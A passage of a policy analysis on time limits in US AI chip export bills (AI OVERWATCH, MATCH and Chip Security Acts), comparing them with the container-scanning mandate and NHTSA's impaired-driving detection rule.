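The Chip Security Act has no expiry date, but press reports describe time limits in the two bills that Scott approved alongside it. According to those reports, the AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of the most powerful AI chips to China for 18 months, but the bill's April and June 2026 texts set no end date for the ban. The reports also say the MATCH Act would extend American controls to chipmaking machines from allied countries, but only after giving those countries 150 days to adopt their own controls. The House and Senate versions of that bill differ on what happens if officials do nothing.

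### A two-year ban with no end date

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, the bill would require an export licence for chips above one threshold and bar BIS from allowing sales to China of chips above a higher one.

The main measure is "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores just under 16,000. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), dated 30 April, requires a licence for data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more and classes those that score 21,000 or more as "restricted". Blackwell chips are over the higher limit. Any chip first marketed after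 1 January 2026 is restricted if it scores 4,800 or more, so Nvidia couldn't avoid the restriction by designing a new chip that scores just under 21,000.

The bill's April text and the amendment that Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, offered to the House defence bill in June would both require BIS to refuse every licence for a restricted chip going to China or another "country of concern". Neither sets an end date. Yet Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, told Roll Call that the bill would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years, and *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026) describes the ban simply as lasting two years.

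The "two years" presumably comes from a different clause, which prevents BIS from changing the thresholds until 24 months after the Secretary of Commerce sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. BIS could then raise the limit and let Blackwells through, but only if:

- the change would not harm national security;
- the Secretary had consulted two congressional committees and updated the strategy at least 30 days earlier;
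- a majority of the committee of agencies that reviews export licences approved.

If nobody acted, the ban would continue. Ending it would require a new national security judgement, but the bill doesn't specify what evidence the agencies would need.

The Senate's version may work differently. *Tech: Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on the website of the bill's Senate sponsor, Jim Banks, said in July that the Senate text would shorten the ban from two years to 18 months. Banks's announcement, carried in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), says the bill takes Trump's existing policy and "extends it for 18 months", which sounds like an expiry date. But Faisal reported in December that the ban would last "at least" 18 months, which sounds more like a shorter freeze on the thresholds.

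If it is a real expiry date and the period runs from a signature on 18 December 2026, the ban would end on 18 June 2028, during a presidential campaign. None of these reports mentions a required review before then. In the April and June texts, a restricted chip is also a "covered" chip, so if Congress kept that structure and only the ban lapsed, each Blackwell sale would still need a licence. BIS could also keep refusing licences under its general powers, because the end of the ban would not require it to approve them.

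### A temporary ban that ends with a report

The April and June texts do include a temporary ban, but on the less powerful chips, such as the H200. They cancel existing licences and, until 14 days after Congress receives the strategy, require BIS to refuse new applications within one business day. Among other things, the strategy must estimate China's chip production in fiscal years 2026 and 2027. It must also determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. Much of the debate over H200 sales is about that question.

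This is a study-first provision in reverse, because the restriction starts at once and the study is the condition for lifting it. But the ban would end after 14 days whether the strategy found all H200 sales dangerous or recommended them.

The strategy also has no deadline. A Secretary who favoured exports could send Congress a thin document in the first month, while one who opposed them could prolong the ban by never finishing it. The Blackwell thresholds would then stay fixed too. On a strict reading, the Secretary couldn't complete the strategy before October 2027, because fiscal year 2027 ends on 30 September, but officials would probably use estimates rather than wait.

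Delay might not cost Nvidia much at first. Faisal reports that the company has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. But it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, and the bill's separate limits on memory speed might cover some of those.

### Thirty days for Congress to object

After the temporary ban, BIS would have to send Congress each proposed licence for an H200-class chip 30 days before approving it. BIS would have to certify, with its analysis attached, that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans or the American lead in total computing power. It would also have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military or intelligence services. An honest official could rarely be sure of the last part, so the certification may become either a near-ban or a formality.

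Under Mast's June amendment, Congress could block the sale by enacting a joint resolution within the 30-day waiting period. The President could veto the resolution, and his own administration would have proposed the licence. Mast modelled the procedure on the one Congress has for arms sales. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. The waiting period is therefore more useful for publicity than for stopping a sale. The April Senate text has the waiting period but not the joint resolution.

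The June amendment also has a mistake in its summer timetable. BIS must wait 60 days instead of 30 if it notifies Congress between 10 July and 7 September, when members are often away. But a joint resolution still counts only if it is enacted within 30 days, so the longer wait gives Congress no more time to use this procedure.

Darrell Issa, a Republican who voted "present" in January, worried that congressional review would delay chip production and suggested moving the review to the start of the application process. This would reduce the delay, but Congress would see less of BIS's evidence.

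### How the MATCH Act gives allies time

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. Some of the most important come from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, so a U.S. ban alone might only move sales to foreign competitors. The bill would have U.S. officials negotiate first, then impose U.S. rules on countries that hadn't adopted matching ones.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, as it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), prepared for that meeting, sets out these steps:

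1. By day 90 after enactment, officials identify the machines and Chinese factories that need controls.
2. By day 120, they report to Congress on their talks with allies.
3. By day 240, they either certify that all the allied supplier countries have matching controls or list the ones that don't.
4. Without that certification, the Secretary of Commerce must extend American controls to equipment from the listed countries, for example by restricting the use of American components in it.

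The head of BIS and the Secretary of State decide whether an ally has done enough, in coordination with the Secretaries of Energy and Defense. An ally doesn't have to copy the American rules if its own have "the same practical effect", but the bill has no test for this. The version that the sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered to the House defence bill in June would let officials keep their certification confidential. That may help an ally that doesn't want to be seen yielding to American pressure, but it would stop outsiders from checking the judgement.

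The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), introduced on 2 April, gave allies 150 days to act. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced eleven days later, gave them the same deadline. The House substitute raised it to 240 days, but Faisal reported a 150-day deadline in December.

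| Version | Time for allies | Longest extension | If officials send Congress no finding | Servicing machines in restricted Chinese factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April | 150 days | 90 days | Commerce must extend controls, but has no list of countries | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Senate bill, 13 April | 150 days | 90 days | Commerce has no duty to extend controls | Licence needed, normally refused |
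| House substitute, April, and amendment, June | 240 days | 60 days | Same as the House bill | Licence needed |
| Reported final text, December | 150 days | Not reported | Not reported | US permission needed |

According to Faisal, the softened rule requires permission for servicing instead of banning it. The House substitute had already made much the same change in April, so the final text may combine the Senate's deadline with the House's servicing rule.

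The fourth column of the table matters more than the number of days. Under the House texts, the Secretary must extend controls unless officials certify that the allies have acted. However, the main controls apply only to equipment from countries on the officials' list. If the officials sent neither a certification nor a list, the Secretary would have to extend the main controls but would have no allied country to apply them to, though the servicing rule would still apply.

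Under the Senate bill, the Secretary extends controls to a country only if officials certify that it hasn't acted, that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would materially undermine national security. Officials who wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Netherlands could certify nothing. This would violate the law's deadline, but American controls would not automatically extend to ASML.

### Whether 150 days is long enough

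Recent history suggests that 150 days is too short. The United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022, and news of an agreement with Japan and the Netherlands broke on 27 January 2023. Japan's rules took effect on 23 July, 177 days after that news, and the Dutch rules on 1 September, 217 days after it. Both countries would therefore have missed a 150-day deadline even if the talks had finished on the first day.

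Japan's rules came 289 days after the American rules, and the Netherlands' came 329 days after. The introduced bills allow at most 240 days, including the extension, and the House substitute allows at most 300. Only Japan would have met the 300-day deadline. Allies might move faster under a legal threat, and they can now amend existing rules instead of writing new ones. But a cooperating ally could still miss the deadline because of its own legal procedures.

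The bills include a waiver that gives an ally extra time if American officials certify that the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. This is a good conditional deadline because the extra time depends on evidence of progress, but officials can use the waiver only once.

More time also lets Chinese factories stockpile machines, as noted in the waiver clause. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 24 per cent in the second quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, as the Dutch rules were taking effect. ASML said it was filling old orders, so a rush to beat the rules may not explain all of the increase.

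The House versions of the MATCH Act also have a true sunset clause that ends the Act five years after enactment. Until then, American officials must review the list of machines and factories every year. Congress would therefore have several reports before deciding whether to renew the Act, although these focus more on whether allies have matching controls than on whether those controls have slowed China's chip industry.

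### The research on expiring laws

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) is the best-known defence of laws that expire. Gersen argues that they suit newly recognised risks, where a legislature has to act before it knows much but will soon learn more. Supporters of a temporary law need a majority to renew it, whereas a permanent law stays in force unless opponents can assemble a majority to repeal it. Expiry can also strengthen Congress against the executive branch, because an agency that wants a law renewed has a reason to share what it knows. This would be useful with chip security, where the Secretary of Commerce and Nvidia hold most of the evidence.

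Sofia Ranchordás sets a stricter standard in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). She distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation, in which lawmakers try a rule on a limited group for a limited time and then use the results to decide whether to extend it to everyone. Such an experiment needs a stated aim, criteria for success and an evaluation planned from the start. By this standard, an 18-month ban on all Blackwell sales to China would be temporary but hardly an experiment, because it has no comparison group or measure of success.

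Legislatures often renew expiring laws without much review. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. It also keeps funding programmes whose legal authorisation has run out, and the Congressional Budget Office counted more than $500 billion of such funding in 2024. *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (Kearney, 1990) found that 36 American states had adopted laws under which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. A dozen had already repealed or suspended those laws, partly because the reviews took so much work.

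The PATRIOT Act has a more mixed record. In 2006 Congress made 14 of its 16 expiring provisions permanent. The government used one of the other two, the section that Congress renewed seven times, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme, Congress ended bulk collection when the section came up for renewal in 2015, and in 2020 it let the broader power lapse. The expiry date gave critics an opportunity, but the important new evidence came from Snowden's leak.

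Even a planned evaluation may not show whether a rule worked. The 1994 federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons and large magazines had a ten-year sunset and a required study. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper et al., 2004) found no clear effect on gun violence, partly because millions of older magazines remained legal. Congress let the ban expire in September 2004. Chips already abroad could likewise make it harder to measure the effect of a rule that covers only new exports.

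Sunsets may also do harm. Rebecca Kysar (2006) argues in *The Sun Also Rises* that temporary tax breaks invite repeated lobbying and let politicians collect contributions from the companies that depend on renewal. As a chip rule's expiry date approached, exporters could lobby against renewal and companies selling tracking services could lobby for it.

Uncertainty about renewal can also discourage investment. The American tax credit for wind power lapsed at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, and new wind installations fell by more than 70 per cent in the year after each lapse. Merrill Jones Barradale's *Impact of Public Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment* (2010) attributes these swings mainly to uncertainty about renewal, which stalled negotiations between developers and power companies. Unlike a subsidised investment, compliance with a legal duty can't lawfully be put off, but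 a company can choose a cheaper and less durable way to comply.

### A sunset on a rule that makes companies build something

The Chip Security Act would give exporters that choice, because it accepts inspections as well as location software. Suppose a small chip maker could either inspect its customers for $6 million a year, or build a tracking system for $20 million and run it for $1 million a year. Over three years, inspections would cost $18 million and tracking $23 million. Over six years, they would cost $36 million and $26 million. If the rule were set to expire after three years, the company would build the system only if it thought the chance of a three-year extension was above one in three.

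The two main complaints about sunset clauses therefore partly offset each other. If Congress renews the rule out of habit, companies will invest as though it were permanent, but nobody will reconsider it. If Congress might let the rule lapse, the review has some value, but companies have more reason to delay investing.

Expiry suits a sales ban better than a duty to build. Companies can resume sales when a ban ends, although they may have lost customers to Chinese competitors. But by the time a duty to build ends, a company has already spent its $20 million. Congress would then be deciding only whether tracking was worth another $1 million a year, and might reasonably renew it even if the system had never been worth building. A sunset clause would therefore save little if most of the cost of a premature mandate came at the start, and more if the main problem were a running cost, such as the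 staff needed to investigate false alarms.

Nvidia has already built its location tool, so a sunset clause would mainly affect smaller chip makers. They would also have less time to recover their costs if the sunset period started at enactment. A five-year sunset on a requirement that begins after one year would leave them four years, which is exactly how long tracking takes to break even with inspections in the example above.

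## Scanning every shipping container: a mandate passed before the pilot reported

The Chip Security Act has no pilot phase, but Congress ordered one in 2006 for a comparable problem. The pilot was meant to test whether foreign ports could scan every shipping container bound for the United States, to stop terrorists from smuggling in a nuclear weapon. As with chips, the checks had to take place in countries where American officials have little authority. In August 2007, two months before the pilot began, Congress made the scanning compulsory from July 2012. The government has since postponed that deadline at least three times, but the requirement is still law.

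### From six conditions to a fixed date

President George W. Bush signed the SAFE Port Act on 13 October 2006. The act gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to choose three foreign ports and a year to get them scanning every container loaded there for the United States. The Secretary then had 180 days to report on how well the system detected nuclear material, what it cost, how it affected the speed of cargo and whether other ports could use it.

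The Act also contained a worldwide mandate, with a study-first condition attached. The Secretary had to extend scanning to all US-bound containers "as soon as possible, but not before" determining that the system:

- met the pilot's requirements, such as scanning every container and resolving every radiation alarm;
- had a low enough false alarm rate;
- could run in foreign ports;
- could work with existing systems where necessary;
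- would not significantly disrupt trade;
- would automatically flag suspicious cargo.

The mandate had no deadline and could not take effect until all six tests were met. The Secretary didn't formally have to wait for the pilot's report, but probably couldn't have made those findings without it.

Congress replaced this arrangement less than ten months later. Under the *Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act of 2007*, no container may enter the United States from 1 July 2012 unless it has gone through both an imaging machine and a radiation detector abroad before loading. The Secretary can postpone the deadline for two years at a time, for one port or many, by certifying that at least two of six problems exist. Five correspond to the last five conditions above, and the sixth is that the equipment isn't available to buy.

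If the scanners worked well but raised far too many false alarms, that problem alone would have blocked the mandate under the 2006 law. Under the 2007 law, the mandate would still go ahead, because one problem isn't enough for an extension. If the Secretary made no finding at all, the 2006 mandate would have stayed dormant, but the 2007 mandate would take effect.

The new text gave the pilot's lessons only one explicit legal role, helping the Secretary set a deadline earlier than July 2012. The Secretary could cite poor results as evidence for an extension, but the deadline didn't depend on the results.

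Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that after the 2007 Act they treated the pilot as the first phase of the requirement rather than a test of feasibility (*Supply Chain Security*, 2009). Several of the foreign governments taking part still thought they had agreed to a temporary trial.

### Three small ports and four difficult ones

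US Customs and Border Protection ("Customs") ran the pilot with the Department of Energy. A lorry carried each container past a radiation detector and through a machine that made an X-ray or gamma-ray image. A smuggler could shield nuclear material from the detector, but the shielding would show up in the image as a dense object. Cameras read the container's number, and software sent all the data to American officers, who could ask the local authorities to open the container.

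The first three ports, Qasim in Pakistan, Puerto Cortés in Honduras and Southampton in Britain, were fully operational on 12 October 2007. They handled 51,937 US-bound containers in the first four months, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Report to Congress on Integrated Scanning System Pilots*. Customs also tried to set up more limited scanning at four ports with busier or more complicated traffic.

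GAO compared the number of containers scanned with the number each port shipped. The table gives the imaging rates. Radiation detection rates were the same or up to two percentage points lower.

| Port | Share of its US-bound containers scanned | Its share of all US-bound containers, 2008 | Position in mid-2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasim | 86% | 0.3% | Still scanning |
| Puerto Cortés | 78% | 1.9% | Still scanning |
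| Southampton | 56% | 0.2% | Still scanning, without British customs staff |
| Hong Kong | 3% | 9.2% | Ended in April 2009 after 16 months at one of nine terminals |
| Busan, South Korea | 5% | 7.4% | Scanning at one of eight terminals since March 2009 |
| Salalah, Oman | None | 0.6% | Postponed with no start date |
| Singapore | None | Not given | Withdrew before starting |

No port reached 100 per cent, and those that came closest were small. The 2006 law called for ports with "differing levels of trade volume", but the first three pilot ports ranked 21st, 61st and 63rd among ports shipping to the United States. U.S. Customs and Border Protection acknowledged that it had also benefited from cooperative governments, and that the United States had paid for most of the equipment.

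Within those limits, the pilot produced some good results. Scanning took three to five minutes per container, including an officer's review of the image, and investigating a radiation alarm took another five to ten. The feared bottlenecks didn't appear, and Southampton handled record volumes during the trial. Shippers sent more cargo through Qasim because they expected American ports to clear it faster. Hong Kong officials, however, told GAO that the statistics showed no such benefit there.

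The main obstacle was transshipment, in which a container arrives on one ship and leaves on another. The small ports could put scanners at their gates, because most of their cargo came in by road. A transshipped container never passes through the gate and may be on the dock only briefly. Port officials told GAO that about half of US-bound containers at Hong Kong were transshipped, as were 87 per cent at Singapore and 99 per cent at Salalah. The acting head of Customs testified in April 2009 that no proven technology could scan transshipped containers.

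The machines were also unreliable. Customs admitted in its *Report Update to Congress on Integrated Scanning System Pilot* that, at Southampton, a key part of the imaging system needed 15 repairs and 48 per cent of the containers that went through the scanning lane were not imaged. At Hong Kong the figure was 29 per cent. Some drivers went through too fast for a clear picture. British lorries can be nearly a foot taller than American ones, so engineers had to alter the scanner before loaded lorries could fit through it.

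Other problems had nothing to do with engineering. British privacy law stopped officials from sharing images of transshipped containers unless a radiation alarm had gone off. Drivers in Hong Kong and Busan could refuse to go through the imaging machine over fears of radiation. DP World, the Southampton terminal's operator, cut the data link to the American team for almost three months in 2008. Few of these problems would have come up in a laboratory test, and they are the best argument for running a pilot where a rule will apply.

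However, the pilot showed much more about how many containers a port could scan than about the most important technical question, whether the scans would detect a hidden weapon or nuclear material. U.S. Customs and Border Protection had tested the detector, the imaging machine and the handheld device separately, but had not tested whether the combined system could find a hidden weapon. It also didn't know how far naturally radioactive cargo, such as some ceramic tiles, might mask nuclear material.

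### What scanning everything would cost

The two departments spent nearly $60 million in the 2007 fiscal year and almost $97 million by June 2009. Jayson Ahern, then deputy head of Customs, told a House subcommittee that setting up each of the first three ports cost about $30 million, as Biesecker reported. GAO's later breakdown gives much lower totals of $5 million to $14 million per port, plus $30 million that the departments couldn't attribute to any port. Salalah cost the most, about $18 million, though it hadn't scanned any containers.

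Customs estimated that worldwide scanning would need about 2,100 lanes at $9.7 million each, or roughly $20 billion, but admitted that the figure was rough. Security Magazine's *U.S.-Bound Cargo Screening Delayed Until 2014* reports that *The Boston Globe* found estimates ranging from $200 million to at least $16 billion. Part of the uncertainty was about who would pay, which neither law specified. Foreign officials told GAO that they wouldn't pay for a measure that mainly protected Americans.

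The most careful estimate came nine years after the mandate, in CBO's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*. CBO priced several options over ten years:

| Option | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Scan everything at all 453 foreign ports | $22 billion to $32 billion |
| Scan everything at the busiest 121, and reroute the remaining 3% of containers through them | $12 billion to $22 billion |
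| Image every container on arrival in the United States | $4 billion to $8 billion more than current practice |
| Image 10% on arrival, instead of about 5% | $1 billion to $2 billion more than current practice |

Imaging about 5 per cent of containers, as Customs was doing, would cost $1.3 billion over the same period. Customs was also checking all arriving containers for radiation. Moving the checks abroad has a clear advantage, because a bomb could go off in an American port before anyone there scanned it. But CBO couldn't tell how much any option would reduce smuggling, because a terrorist could use a yacht or a lorry from Mexico instead. It also warned that the two overseas options could cost roughly twice as much if other countries demanded the same checks on American exports.

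GAO cites studies that put the cost of an attack on an American port at $58 billion to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, scanning at all 453 ports would pay for itself if it cut the chance of an attack over ten years by two to three percentage points. At $58 billion, it would have to cut that chance by about 38 to 55 points, which is implausible if the original risk was low, as Customs maintained. The pilot gave Congress a much better idea of the cost of scanning but hardly any information about the benefit.

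### The extensions

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told GAO in 2009 that it would miss the 2012 deadline and planned one extension for every foreign port. It has to give Congress evidence for an extension 60 days before it takes effect and explain how it will get scanning started as early as possible. The law doesn't limit the number of renewals. CBO counted three extensions by June 2016:

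1. **From July 2012 to July 2014.** In 2009 DHS expected to certify that scanning would significantly disrupt trade and that the machines couldn't automatically flag suspicious cargo. When it postponed the deadline, officials publicly emphasised the cost, the technical difficulties and the problem of getting other countries to agree.
2. **From July 2014 to July 2016.** DHS again needed at least two of the six grounds.
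3. **From July 2016 to July 2018.** The Secretary's letter of May 2016 promised to "work towards meeting" the requirement. According to The Maritime Executive's *The 100 Percent Solution*, it dropped the negative language of an earlier letter, and DHS asked for ideas on how to achieve 100 per cent scanning.

The pilot supported one of the two planned grounds better than the other. It clearly confirmed that the machines had no automatic alarm for suspicious images, so an officer had to examine each one. The evidence on trade was less direct, because the small ports saw no serious delays and the large transshipment ports had scanned almost nothing. The trade ground therefore rested largely on reasonable forecasts, including Singapore's own, that the pilot had not tested.

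DHS would have had to grant further extensions in 2018, 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026 for unscanned containers to remain legal. It presumably did, since container trade has continued. The mandate appears unchanged in a June 2025 print of the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* and in a later unofficial copy of *Title 6, Domestic Security*. A copy of the U.S. Code updated in September 2026 also still includes the 2006 pilot provision.

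Congress returned to the subject in October 2018 but only ordered more study. DHS must now ask for proposals for better scanning technology at least every five years and measure the false alarm rate and delays. It may also run a pilot at up to four ports. This time the ports are American, so the pilot wouldn't need foreign consent, but it also wouldn't test scanning at foreign ports, which had proved the hardest part of the mandate.

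### Did the extensions become a way to avoid trying?

When DHS announced the first extension, one defender of the mandate complained, "We're not just missing the boat, we could be missing the bomb." Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, had been more measured when the pilot's report appeared in 2008. In *Senators Respond to DHS Report on 100 Percent Cargo Screening*, he welcomed the results from small ports but objected that DHS had no clear plan for what to do next. He wanted DHS to test larger ports, then either proceed or explain why it couldn't.

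The record gives him a good deal of support. The 2006 law required an analysis of whether scanning could expand to other ports, and GAO found in 2009 that Customs hadn't done one. DHS replied that its published reports covered the question, but GAO disagreed. Before the 2012 deadline, GAO testified that Customs still hadn't assessed feasibility or identified alternatives. DHS was about to postpone the mandate as unworkable without having completed the study that could have tested that conclusion.

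DHS also turned down ways to make partial progress. In January 2009 four international terminal operators proposed to buy and run the scanners themselves, recover the cost through fees and have equipment working at their terminals in about 18 months. Their proposal exempted transshipped cargo. Customs refused, partly because companies that earn money by moving containers quickly might not check the scans properly. That was a serious objection, but Customs could have tested the idea at one terminal. The objection applies equally to chip makers checking their own customers.

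The blanket extension excused even the ports that had managed to scan most of their containers. Customs had considered deciding port by port, which it thought would require a two-week survey of each. One team would need about 23 years to survey the 611 ports that shipped to the United States in 2008, but ten teams would need little more than two. A better argument against selective extensions was that exempt ports could take business from those that had paid for scanners.

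Officials also doubted the mandate itself and preferred to concentrate on high-risk containers. Senator Susan Collins, the committee's senior Republican, agreed that scanning everything regardless of risk was "misguided". The European Parliament called for repeal in 2008. At one pilot port, GAO found that the programme had made the host government less willing to help inspect suspicious containers under an older agreement. The extensions may therefore have both avoided harm and given DHS an easy way to stop working on the problem.

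The 2007 Act had no smaller scanning requirement to fall back on, such as one limited to ports where most cargo came through the gates. The only alternative to the full requirement was to delay it for another two years. The same section of the Act did include a fallback for container seals. If DHS didn't issue its own security rule by April 2008, an existing international standard would apply from that October.

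### Whether the mandate had to wait

Congress would have lost little by waiting for the pilot. The report was due on 13 April 2008 and came out at least six weeks late, still about four years before the scanning deadline of July 2012. After reading it, Congress could have passed the same mandate with the same deadline, chosen a cheaper measure, or limited the duty to cargo that ports knew how to scan. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the mandate, argued in *Scanning for Common Sense* that the results created a problem for Congress because it had already legislated, and proposed that a commission study the alternatives.

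The pilot was still useful because it gave DHS evidence to support the extensions. Without those extensions, the law would have stopped most container trade with the United States in July 2012. But the pilot's results came too late to prevent the mandate and didn't persuade Congress to repeal it. The 2006 wording set no legal deadline for DHS to keep postponing, and it would probably have led to the same amount of scanning, since no Secretary could honestly have made all six findings.

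A trial in a chip bill could prevent a premature mandate only if the bill made the mandate wait for the trial's result, as the 2006 law did. Even that wording would bind only the Secretary, because Congress could remove it before the first results arrived, as it did in 2007.

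## Drunk-driving detection in cars: a deadline that depends on an agency finding

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 orders the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes car-safety standards, to require every new passenger car to detect drunk or impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. Carmakers have no duty until NHTSA issues a rule, whereas the duty in the container-scanning law would have taken effect in 2012 if the government had done nothing. NHTSA can postpone the rule if it finds that no standard would yet meet the usual legal tests. The rule was due in November 2024, and NHTSA still hasn't issued it.

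### The clause step by step

The technology must work "passively", which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action from the people in the car. It can monitor how someone drives, measure whether their blood alcohol has reached the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre in most states, or do both. The text, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, sets out these steps:

1. By 15 November 2024, three years after enactment, the Secretary of Transportation must issue a final rule through NHTSA.
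2. The rule must pass the tests for any federal car-safety standard. It must be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and use objective terms. The Secretary must also consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate for the type of vehicle.
3. If the Secretary determines that a standard cannot pass those tests in time, the Secretary may extend the deadline by up to three years, to 15 November 2027.
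4. By the original deadline, and at least once a year until the rule is issued, the Secretary must send Congress a report. It must explain the delay, describe the technology already in cars, assess whether carmakers could install it and give an expected timeline.
5. If there is still no rule by 15 November 2031, the Secretary must report on the obstacles and recommend what Congress should do.
6. Carmakers must comply between two and three years after the rule comes out.

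If NHTSA used the whole extension and gave carmakers the longest lead time, the requirement would start in November 2030.

The third and fifth steps are hard to reconcile. The outer limit is 2027, yet the section also plans for a rule four years after that, with another report as the only consequence. NHTSA reads the section as requiring a rule only if the rule would pass the tests. On that reading, the 2027 date limits the extension but doesn't require the Secretary to issue an impracticable standard. Arguably, the Secretary must issue a rule by 2027 regardless, but a rule that failed the tests would be open to challenge in court.

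The tests are fairly well defined. In its advance notice of January 2024, NHTSA explained that "practicable" covers technical feasibility, cost and public acceptance. The technology need not be ready when the rule is issued, but courts have warned against standards with many known technical problems and no agreed solutions. One court wrote that a system could hardly be practicable if it annoyed drivers so much that they deactivated it. Federal law lets people disable safety equipment in their own cars, so an unpopular detector might save few lives. The "feasible and appropriate" wording in the chip bill of May 2025 has no comparable definition.

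### The missed deadline

NHTSA published the advance notice on 5 January 2024, nearly 26 months into its 36-month deadline. An advance notice asks the public questions before an agency proposes a rule. NHTSA had ten months left to write a proposal, collect comments on it and issue a final version, so it was very unlikely to meet the deadline.

NHTSA sent Congress the first of the required annual reports, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), on 13 December 2024, four weeks late. The agency was still reviewing more than 18,000 comments. It sent the second report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), about 14 months later and wrote that the earlier findings "have not changed materially". Both reports have a section on the expected timeline, but neither gives a date.

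NHTSA had still not issued regulations in October 2026, according to Fix (2026), in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, an opinion column critical of the technology. If NHTSA had met the original deadline, carmakers would have had to comply by November 2027 at the latest. Many people online believed that the government would start switching off cars in 2027. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports, in *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*, corrected this belief.

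### What the sensors can and can't do

NHTSA has worked with the car industry on alcohol sensors since 2008. Their breath sensor draws in air from around the driver and uses infrared light to measure alcohol and carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide shows how diluted the breath is, which helps tell whether it came from the driver. A second sensor, built into the start button or steering wheel, shines infrared light into the skin.

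The programme released its first design in December 2021, for vehicle fleets. It required the driver to blow towards the sensor, so it wasn't passive. It also reacted to alcohol above 0.02, which would stop many people who could legally drive. In the 2024 report, NHTSA expected a breath sensor for the 0.08 limit by the end of 2025, plus 18 to 24 months to build it into cars. That would have put it on sale in the second half of 2027, around the time of the outer limit. But in February 2026, NHTSA reported that the sensors still weren't ready for cars sold to the public.

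Cameras that monitor the driver are common, but most are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. An NHTSA review of 331 technologies found no product on sale that could measure a driver's alcohol level or identify alcohol impairment during a drive. In simulator research at the University of Iowa, separate algorithms recognised drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, but gave mixed results when researchers tested them on a different kind of impairment. Driver-assistance features could also make drunk drivers harder to detect by hiding their weaving.

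NHTSA also needs a test that lets a carmaker know for certain whether a car will pass. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but no production car has a breath or touch sensor that NHTSA could use for the rest of this research. This resembles the Catch-22 that supporters of the chip bill complained about.

Even a perfect detector would not settle what the car should do when the driver has been drinking. The system can keep a parked car from moving, but if it detects alcohol on a motorway, stopping the car in its lane could cause a crash.

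### What 99.9 per cent accuracy means

Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, or about 622 million a day. A detector that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would make about 622,000 errors a day, or 227 million a year. Nearly all of these errors would affect sober drivers, because nearly all drivers are sober. Someone who made 1,000 trips a year would be stranded about once a year.

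NHTSA gives a lower figure of "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and drunk drivers missed, but doesn't explain how it got there. The range would make sense if only 1 to 10 per cent of trips carried the one-in-1,000 risk, such as trips by people who had drunk a little. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reports that Ann Carlson, then NHTSA's acting head, gave a higher figure, speaking of nearly a billion trips a day and a possible million false positives.

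NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one for every 1,800 trips. Under the table's assumptions, the detector catches every one of these episodes, and only the rate at which it correctly clears sober drivers varies.

| Sober drivers correctly cleared | Sober drivers stopped per day | Sober drivers stopped per year | Share of all stops that are mistakes |
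|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.2 million | 2.3 billion | 95% |
| 99.9% | 622,000 | 227 million | 64% |
| 99.99% | 62,000 | 23 million | 15% |
| 99.999% | 6,200 | 2.3 million | 2% |

At 99.9 per cent accuracy, almost two-thirds of the people the system stopped would be sober. It might also stop the same sober people repeatedly. NHTSA asked in its advance notice whether stress or old age could produce some of the eye and facial signs that cameras look for.

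NHTSA said in 2026 that it knew of no technology that was even claimed to come close to 99.9 per cent. The Heritage Foundation, which had also opposed the scanning mandate, argued that even 99.99 per cent would be unacceptable. Requiring more than that would set a very high standard for a device that could prevent thousands of deaths.

### Lives saved and lives lost to delay

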